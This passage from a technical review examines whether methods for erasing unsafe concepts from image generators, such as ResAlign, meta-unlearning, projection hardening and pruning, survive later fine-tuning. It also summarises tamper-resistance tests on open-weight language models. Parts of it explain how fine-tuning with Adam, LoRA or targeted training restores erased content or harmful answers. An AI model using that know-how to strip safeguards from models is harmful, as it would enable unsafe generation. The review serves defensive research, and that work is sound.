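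Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation: the extra term moves the model towards a flat region where small changes to the weights have little effect on the harm loss. Their derivation treats fine-tuning as a small random change, whereas real fine-tuning follows a gradient. It also shows that the objective lowers the total curvature of the harm loss. Lower curvature means a flatter surface only if the curvature starts out positive, but this loss is a diffusion loss with its sign reversed, so its curvature may well start out negative.

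### How ResAlign holds up after harmless training

Li and colleagues erased sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained all the weights for 200 steps on harmless pictures of characters and art styles from selected parts of DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. The table gives the share of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts that NudeNet flagged, averaged over three runs. SafeGen is another method for erasing unsafe content, and the two versions of LCFDSD are designed to separate clean from harmful pictures in the model's internal space.

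| Method | Before further training | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID before further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.0% | – | – | 16.9 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.9 |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% | 17.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.3 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 47.2 |
| LCFDSD-LT | 18.3% | 24.7% | 28.3% | 31.7 |
| IMMA | – | 7.5% | 13.2% | – |
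| Meta-unlearning | – | 11.3% | 15.2% | – |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.2 |

All three methods that rehearse fine-tuning did better on DiffusionDB than every method that doesn't, and ResAlign did best by a wide margin. But its rate there still rose from about one image in 700 to one in 15.

Li and colleagues say their method outperforms IMMA and meta-unlearning partly because both ignore how the fine-tuned weights depend on the released ones. This doesn't match Gao and colleagues' description of meta-unlearning, in which the gradient passes back through the inner step. The wider range of rehearsals is a more convincing explanation, given the results when Li and colleagues added the components one by one. They also had to adapt IMMA, which its developers designed to stop people teaching a model specific content, so its score may understate how well a version built for this task could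 perform.

Part of ResAlign's low rate comes from gradient ascent, which can make the model produce distorted, mosaic-like pictures for unsafe prompts and related ones. Replacing gradient ascent with ESD's loss makes the outputs more sensible but weakens the protection. With ESD's loss, the rate was 6.1% before further training, 8.2% after LoRA training on DreamBench++ and 11.8% after LoRA training on DiffusionDB. Plain ESD began at nearly the same rate and rose to 16.6% and 22.1% respectively, although Li and colleagues trained all the weights in that test instead of using LoRA. The rehearsal therefore seems to help even without gradient ascent.

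ResAlign also worked on newer models. SDXL's rate rose from 3.3% to 4.4% after LoRA training on the first of the same two collections, and to 5.9% after training on the second. For PonyDiffusion, a popular community model, the rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% and 6.7%, respectively.

### What do honest users lose?

Making a model degrade during fine-tuning could harm users who have done nothing wrong. IMMA affects every user, because it makes the model worse at generating other objects even before any further training. Meta-unlearning ties the damage to fine-tuning towards the erased concept, which is fairer if legitimate fine-tuning doesn't also trigger it.

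If a clothing shop fine-tuned a meta-unlearned model on pictures of swimwear, the model might get worse at drawing people. Those pictures show a lot of skin, so their gradient could resemble the one that meta-unlearning makes conflict with the gradient from ordinary pictures. Gao and colleagues found no loss of quality after 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmless pictures, but none of the prompts for those pictures mentioned people.

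The damage may not even deter the people it is meant for. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a meta-unlearned model on nude pictures and prompted it for a picture of a woman after each of the first 12 steps. After one step, the picture had no human features. Over the next 11 steps, the figure gradually returned, though the quality stayed fairly low. Continued fine-tuning therefore repaired at least some of the damage it had caused.

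ResAlign interferes less with legitimate fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues used DreamBooth to teach it to generate a particular dog, its pictures scored 0.86 for similarity to the real dog, compared with 0.88 for the original Stable Diffusion. For faces, ResAlign scored 0.55 and the original model 0.57. After each of four such personalisation tests, at most 0.5% of ResAlign's images on the unsafe prompts were flagged, compared with 32% to 36% for the original model. The tests did not include ESD or other erased models, so they don't show how much of this resistance comes from rehearsing fine-tuning during training.

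Computing time is a minor obstacle, since ResAlign takes about an hour on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. Raising the number of rehearsals per update from one to five lengthened training from 44 to 74 minutes and lowered the unsafe rate after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB from 9.2% to 5.4%. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Training peaked at 56 gigabytes for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small model by current standards. A company that can train a large generator can afford the extra hardware, but a volunteer who wants to publish a safer version of someone else's model may not be able to.

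### Does the protection extend beyond the rehearsals?

The most serious criticism is that a model may resist only the kind of fine-tuning that its developer simulated. In an online forum discussion of meta-unlearning, one sceptic said that comparable attempts in language models had all failed, giving some robustness only against specific parameterisations. A parameterisation is one way of writing a given model in numbers. In two consecutive linear layers, for example, multiplying the first matrix by ten and dividing the second by ten leaves every output the same but changes the gradients, so weights that learn slowly in one form may learn quickly in another. The sceptic would not have much confidence in results that lacked a test of this.

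Meta-unlearning is open to this criticism because one of its main terms works by making a gradient small. Gao and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for all their deliberate fine-tuning, and a higher rate might compensate for a smaller gradient. They did vary the optimiser for ESD-u-3, but this made almost no difference (25% to 27% of images contained nudity).

ResAlign holds up better, at least against harmless fine-tuning. Its rehearsals lasted at most 30 steps, but the unsafe rate stayed low through 500 steps of fine-tuning. It withstood two personalisation methods absent from its rehearsals, SVDiff and CustomDiffusion. It also withstood LoRA training at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, ten times the highest rehearsed, with unsafe rates of 1.8% and 5.9% on the two collections.

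Deliberate training on unsafe pictures is harder to resist. ResAlign's unsafe rate rose as Li and colleagues mixed more unsafe pictures into the training data, though it stayed well below the rates of the other methods. Most of those methods came close to the original model's rate once a fifth of the pictures were unsafe. Li and colleagues consider perfect resistance to harmful data very difficult and perhaps impossible.

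### What happened with language models

Such defences have been studied for longer in language models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which also trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, and described it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks in its own evaluation.

Independent tests have been much less favourable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight language models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. A separate program rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or useless) to 1 (fully helpful). Every model reached at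 least 0.74 under the most harmful attack against it.

TAR lowered the worst score for one Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. It also cut the model's accuracy on the knowledge test, measured before any tampering, from about 45% to 18%. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR to three models themselves, it reduced the average harm score on one from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

A "self-degraded" defence, also called SDD but unrelated to the diffusion method, is meant to make a model worse when someone fine-tunes it for harm. The 10% limit should have favoured this defence, because attacks that badly damaged the model did not count. Yet for two of the models tested, the defended version's average harm score under malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended version's. The attackers' search had found settings that restored harmful answers without triggering much damage.

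Defences did better against weaker fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues limited an attack to 64 steps, with 2% harmful data, and tuned the defences against it. Booster, another defence, then cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on a third. Against the full attack, every tuned defence still ended with a harm score of 0.82 or higher.

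This pattern resembles the results for images, where rehearsal helps most against brief or harmless training. The comparison is limited because Hossain and colleagues tested whether models refuse requests, and a model that refuses may still contain the information needed to answer. Many erased image generators similarly keep much of what they need to draw the concept. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes a more optimistic claim about unlearning itself, and its method was not among the defences in *TamperBench*.

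Neither Gao and colleagues' results nor Li and colleagues' main results come from a search like the one in *TamperBench*. Until someone runs such a search on meta-unlearning and ResAlign, the two methods' scores after deliberate training show only how the models respond to a few chosen settings.

Some researchers working on language models have turned from rehearsals to the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered information about dangerous biology out of the data before training. Its models appeared to resist a greater amount of deliberate fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested, although differences in models, data and settings make such comparisons rough. The approach may help less with image models, because a new character such as Sprigatito is probably much easier to teach a model than a large body of knowledge like dangerous biology.

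## Can the weights be arranged so that later updates miss the erased concept?

A defence that simulates fine-tuning may fail when the actual training differs from the simulation. Other researchers therefore try to arrange or remove weights so that later training doesn't restore the erased concept, without predicting what someone will train the model on.

Training on a prompt changes a cross-attention layer's response to an erased name only if the embeddings of the prompt and the name overlap. The same is true of any linear layer and its inputs, so an update misses the erased concept only if the new picture's input is at right angles to the concept's. Eggs and golf balls are both white and round, so their inputs probably overlap, and training on pictures of eggs would then change how the layer responds to golf balls. The condition is hard to enforce because the developer doesn't choose the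 later pictures.

### Projected gradient unlearning in two phases

Aladawi and colleagues adapted projected gradient unlearning (PGU) from image classification, where developers use it to preserve a model's other knowledge during unlearning. They use PGU to "harden" the result after another method, such as ESD, UCE or Receler, has erased the concept.

In the first phase, the developer lists "retain concepts" that look like the erased one. For golf balls, these include ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs. The program runs the model on prompts for them and records the inputs $r$ that reach each layer. It adds up the products $rr^{\top}$ to form a matrix $C$ and finds its eigenvectors, which are the main directions of the recorded inputs. Each eigenvalue $\sigma_i$ measures how much of the inputs' total squared length lies along its eigenvector. The program keeps the $k$ largest, where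 $k$ is the smallest number for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\ \ge\ \gamma\sum_i\sigma_i .$$

The developer sets $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The program makes the chosen eigenvectors the columns of a matrix $M$ and computes $P=MM^{\top}$. Multiplying a vector by $P$ keeps only the part that lies in the span of those eigenvectors.

In the second phase, the developer trains the model for another 100 steps. If ESD did the erasing, these steps use ESD's loss and so continue the erasure. For UCE and Receler, they use the ordinary diffusion loss on the retain prompts. Before each step, the program removes part of each layer's gradient $G$:

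$$G\leftarrow G-GP .$$

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, with weights $w=(1,1)$. The recorded inputs for ping-pong balls all lie along $u=(0.8,0.6)$, so

$$P=uu^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.48\\0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a golf ball produces the input $(4,1)$, and the erasure loss gives the gradient $(4,1)$. The part along $u$ is $(3.04,2.28)$. Subtracting it leaves $(0.96,-1.28)$, which is at right angles to $u$. A step of size 0.25 changes the weights to $(0.76,1.32)$. The output for a ping-pong ball with the input $(4,3)$ is still 7, while the output for the golf ball falls from 5 to 4.36.

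### Better for Van Gogh than for golf balls

Aladawi and colleagues tested PGU on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the ordered fine-tuning test from *The Illusion of Unlearning*, starting with the concepts closest to the erased one. As in that test, they counted a concept as having returned once a classifier found it in at least 30% of images. The table gives the stage at which this happened and the highest detection rate over the ten stages, with the best $\gamma$ for each model.

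| Erased model | Return without PGU | Return with PGU | Peak without PGU | Peak with PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | Stage 6 | None | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| ESD-u, golf ball | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | 75% | 40% |
| ESD-x, Van Gogh | None | None | 19% | 14% |
| ESD-x, golf ball | Stage 4 | Stage 4 | 55% | – |
| UCE, Van Gogh | None | None | 24% | 14% |
| Receler, Van Gogh | None | None | 0% | 0% |
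| Receler, golf ball | None | None | 20% | 25% |

The first row is the best result, and Aladawi and colleagues call it complete protection. At the worst point, however, the classifier still found Van Gogh's style in more than a quarter of the images, just below the 30% threshold. Most of the Van Gogh scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test used 21 or 42 images. In either case, one more image in his style would have pushed the rate over the threshold. The fall from 71.4% is large enough to take seriously, but "none" in the table doesn't mean that the style never appeared.

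The choice of $\gamma$ also matters. With values of 0.5 and 0.7, Van Gogh's style did not return by this definition, but with 0.3 and 0.9 it returned at the eighth stage. Golf balls took longest to return with 0.9, at the fourth stage. Aladawi and colleagues recommend 0.7 when a developer doesn't know which kind of concept it is erasing, although golf balls then returned at the third stage.

PGU didn't help with golf balls erased using ESD-x, whatever the setting or the retain concepts. Aladawi and colleagues attribute this to ESD-x breaking only the link between words and picture, which later training can repair. PGU also can't fix an erasure that failed from the start. After UCE, golf balls still appeared in 80% of images before any further training and in 95% afterward, with or without PGU.

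Hardening takes about six minutes and 12 gigabytes of graphics memory, while meta-unlearning took about two hours and more than 40 gigabytes in the same comparison. Hardening was not always more effective, though. When added to ESD-u, meta-unlearning kept golf balls from returning through all ten stages, with a peak of 22.5%, but it delayed the return of Van Gogh's style only from the sixth stage to the seventh. Aladawi and colleagues suggest using PGU for styles and adding meta-unlearning for objects, although they tested only one style and one object.

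The main paper gives no FID for the hardened models. It also doesn't report how well they learned the ten new concepts, so part of the apparent durability could come from the models learning everything more slowly.

### What does the "guarantee" cover?

The projection applies only during the developer's 100 hardening steps. Someone who later downloads the model trains it with ordinary gradients, and nothing in the weights removes any part of those gradients. This is why Aladawi and colleagues' own golf ball results contradict their description of the projection as "guaranteeing subsequent fine-tuning cannot undo the achieved erasure".

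In the two-dimensional example, the hardened weights were $(0.76,1.32)$. Suppose a user trains the model on a picture whose input is $(1,0)$, and the step raises the first weight by 0.16. The weights are now $(0.92,1.32)$, and the output for the golf ball is back to 5, its value before hardening. The user didn't need pictures of golf balls or any knowledge of the projection.

The mathematics guarantees only that hardening leaves the layer's response unchanged for any input $r$ that lies entirely within the chosen directions. For such an input, $W'r=Wr$, where $W$ and $W'$ are the weights before and after hardening. This helps keep the developer's hardening from damaging the model's ability to generate ping-pong balls, but it doesn't stop a user from restoring golf balls. Even this protection is only approximate in practice, because with $\gamma=0.7$ the chosen directions can leave out up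 to 30% of the recorded inputs' squared length.

The geometric argument would make more sense if the later training were also projected. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers could do this for its customers, but it would protect only part of the erasure. In the example, projected training can move the weights only along the direction that hardening used, so enough steps could reverse the hardening. Changes that ESD had made along the protected directions would survive. Projection would also limit what customers could teach the model. A shop that sells ping-pong balls would struggle to teach it what the shop's new balls look like.

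If the guarantee fails, PGU may still have helped ESD models because hardening them adds 100 steps of erasure. Longer erasure made ESD somewhat more durable in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Running the same 100 steps without the projection would test this explanation, but the PGU paper's tables do not include that control.

Extra erasure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the results changed with $\gamma$ and with the retain concepts even though the loss and the number of steps stayed the same. The projection may steer the erasure towards features that golf balls don't share with eggs or pearls, so that training on other objects would be less likely to restore them. This would not explain UCE's improvement on Van Gogh, where the hardening loss contains no erasure, but the fall from 24% to 14% may reflect a difference of only two images out of 21.

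Other recent erasers use the same geometry to limit the side effects of erasure, a purpose it does support, rather than to make erasure survive a stranger's fine-tuning. *HOSE* (2026) restricts its updates to directions at right angles to the concepts the model should keep, so that erasing one concept interferes less with the others. *OrthoEraser* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find the sensitive directions and the harmless features tied to them, then keeps the suppression at right angles to those features.

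### Making the model slow to relearn

A developer could instead accept that later training will reach the concept and try to make relearning slow. Khoa Tran and Simon Woo take this approach in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*. Let $\Phi_t$ be the model's error on the forget set after $t$ steps of relearning, and $\Phi^*$ the error of a model that has learned the set as well as it can. The relearning convergence delay is

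$$\mathrm{RCD}=\int_0^{\infty}\left(\Phi_t-\Phi^*\right)dt ,$$

the area between the learning curve and the level where it ends up. In practice, the program adds up the gap over a fixed number of steps. If the gap shrinks from 4 to 2, 1 and 0, the delay is 7. If it shrinks from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0, the delay is 10. The measure takes in the whole curve, whereas a count of steps to a threshold uses only one point on it. But it includes no comparison with a never-trained baseline.

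To find out what controls the delay, Tran and Woo analyse relearning by gradient descent on a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ be the largest and smallest curvatures of the bowl at the unlearned weights, and $L$ and $L^*$ the loss there and at the bottom. They prove that

$$0\le\mathrm{RCD}\le\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\left(L-L^*\right).$$

The ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$, called the condition number, is large when the bowl is long and narrow. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$ has a condition number of 100. The steep direction limits the step size to about 1/100. With that step size, $a$ reaches the bottom in one step, while $b$ shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve.

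Tran and Woo therefore try to raise both factors in the upper bound. Their method updates the weights by

$$\theta_t=\alpha\theta_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{init}}-\eta\nabla_{\text{retain}}+c\,\eta\nabla_{\text{forget}} .$$

The first two terms shrink the weights slightly and mix in random numbers, $\theta_{\text{init}}$, drawn as if for a new network. Tran and Woo add this noise because networks tend to have higher condition numbers before training than after. The gradient on the retain set preserves the model's other abilities. The last term is gradient ascent on the forget set, with $c$ below 1 to limit the damage.

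Raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily lengthen the delay. A defender needs a lower bound, an amount of work that nobody can avoid, and here the lower bound is zero. Neural networks also don't have convex losses. Contrary to Tran and Woo's claim, the noise doesn't return the weights to a fresh start, because the algorithm draws new random numbers at every step and these partly cancel out. With $\alpha=0.99$ and no other terms, the weights would settle at about 7% of their usual starting size.

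The method nevertheless worked on image classifiers in the setting it was designed for. Tran and Woo trained a network on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and made it forget a random 30% of the training data. The versions with noise relearned slowly under gradient descent and stayed close to a retrained model, with an average gap of 0.024 to 0.027 across four measures. SalUn also relearned slowly, but its average gap was 0.115 and it had lost much of its accuracy on the data it was meant to keep.

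### The result with Adam

The Stable Diffusion experiment had a different result. Tran and Woo say gradient descent alone can't train this model, so they measured relearning with Adam. They added gradient ascent, noise or both to ESD and SalUn, erased unsafe content, and then retrained the models on that content. In the table, a higher delay means slower relearning.

| Method | Share of images with nudity before relearning | Delay under Adam |
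|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41.3% | 538.0 |
| ESD with gradient ascent | 41.5% | 526.7 |
| ESD with noise | 22.4% | 524.1 |
| ESD with both | 33.0% | 517.2 |
| SalUn | 50.0% | 530.4 |
| SalUn with gradient ascent | 33.7% | 523.8 |
| SalUn with noise | 27.2% | 525.4 |
| SalUn with both | 25.0% | 506.5 |

Every addition shortened the delay. Combining both should have given the strongest defence, but those models relearned fastest, with delays 4% to 5% shorter than those of plain ESD and SalUn. Tran and Woo acknowledge that their models are more susceptible to relearning harmful content and suggest that this is due to Adam's behaviour. In their abstract, they nevertheless claim resistance to relearning in "both classification and generative unlearning tasks".

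The differences are small and are reported without margins of error, so they are better evidence that the protection was missing than that the method made relearning easier. Tran and Woo also did not show that Stable Diffusion had any protection under gradient descent. The noise did improve the initial erasure, roughly halving the share of images with nudity in both cases, but that is not evidence of how long the erasure lasts.

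The narrow valley probably explains Adam's effect. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In the example, $b$ has a small gradient, so Adam enlarges its steps until $b$ moves about as fast as $a$, and the valley that slowed gradient descent hardly slows Adam. Adam helps less when the flat direction mixes many weights, so some defences of this kind may still work. But fine-tuners commonly use Adam or its close relatives, and a defence that works only against plain gradient descent is no real obstacle to them.

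### Setting weights to zero

Pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, looks more final than adjusting them. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) describes its pruning method as "fast, training-free, and permanent". The method prunes weights in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which process each part of the image separately after the attention layers.

To erase Van Gogh's style, the program runs the model on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat". For each weight $W_{ij}$ in a layer's second matrix, it calculates an importance score

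$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\|h_j\|_2 ,$$

where $\|h_j\|_2$ measures how strongly the hidden unit feeding that weight responds across the prompts. The program selects a weight if it ranks near the top of its row for the Van Gogh prompts and also scores higher there than for the plain ones. It collects these weights over roughly the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and sets them all to zero. They make up about 0.12% of the model.

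On the benchmark of 4,703 prompts, pruning cut the number of images with nudity from 796 to 47. Pruning also made the model harder to trick with adversarial prompts. After pruning, the UnlearnDiff search brought back Van Gogh's style, judged by the classifier's top guess, in 2% of attempts, compared with 32% for ESD and 94% for UCE. Pruning was less effective against the search for nudity, which still succeeded 65% of the time. Erasing the English springer, a dog breed, also removed some related breeds.

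Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, let an erasure loss choose the weights. They give every weight a switch and train the switches while the weights themselves stay fixed:

$$\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^p}\ \mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon_{\theta^*\odot m}(x_t,c,t)-y\right\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\theta^*$ holds the $p$ original weights, $m$ holds the switches, $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its switch, and $y$ is the target from ESD or concept ablation. Gradient descent can't train switches that are only on or off, so the program trains values between 0 and 1 and rounds them at the end.

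With ESD's target, pruning turned off only about 12 weights per million to erase nudity. After pruning, 86% of UnlearnDiff's adversarial prompts failed to bring nudity back, compared with 40% for ordinary ESD, and the FID improved slightly, from 14.3 to 13.6. The benefit was less consistent for objects. For parachutes, pruning did better than ESD against UnlearnDiff but worse against P4D, another automated search for adversarial prompts.

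Both papers' main experiments test the erasure against prompts and include no further training, so they don't support calling it "permanent" in the sense of surviving later updates. The conference abstract of *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* also claims that the method eliminates knowledge of the concept, but the evidence it gives is resistance to adversarial prompts.

Training can change a weight that has been set to zero. For a weight $W_{ij}$ in the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, the gradient is $g_ih_j$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's $i$-th output and $h_j$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$. This gradient can be nonzero even when $W_{ij}$ is zero. ConceptPrune leaves the first matrix intact, so the hidden unit still produces $h_j$ and training can start rebuilding the connection at once. Adding a LoRA correction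 to the weight matrix also generally fills in the zeros. The developer of an open-weight model can't prevent this, because keeping the weights at zero during training requires the user's cooperation.

Pruning might still resist harmless training fairly well. If a hidden unit responds mainly to Van Gogh's brushwork, $h_j$ is small for photographs of shoes, and so is the gradient on the pruned weight. Training on pictures in his style, or in a similar one, would produce a much larger gradient. But the selection rule doesn't require the units to respond only to Van Gogh, so the size of this benefit would have to be measured, for example with the harmless fine-tuning that Yuan and colleagues used on DiMUM.

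Pruning also shows where the concept was in the model. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) reports that someone who knows which weights a developer pruned can revive the concept while largely preserving the rest of the model. In its tests, recognition of the erased objects rose from 21% to 66% for the weights that SHS selects and to 68% for those that SalUn selects.

Yang and colleagues present reversibility as an advantage. Their method allows "recoverable erasing", because a developer can keep the original weights and store the switches as a small separate file. That suits a company that runs its own generator and may want to undo an erasure. Before releasing the weights openly, the developer would have to apply the switches to them and keep the originals private. Otherwise, users could restore the concept by deleting the file.
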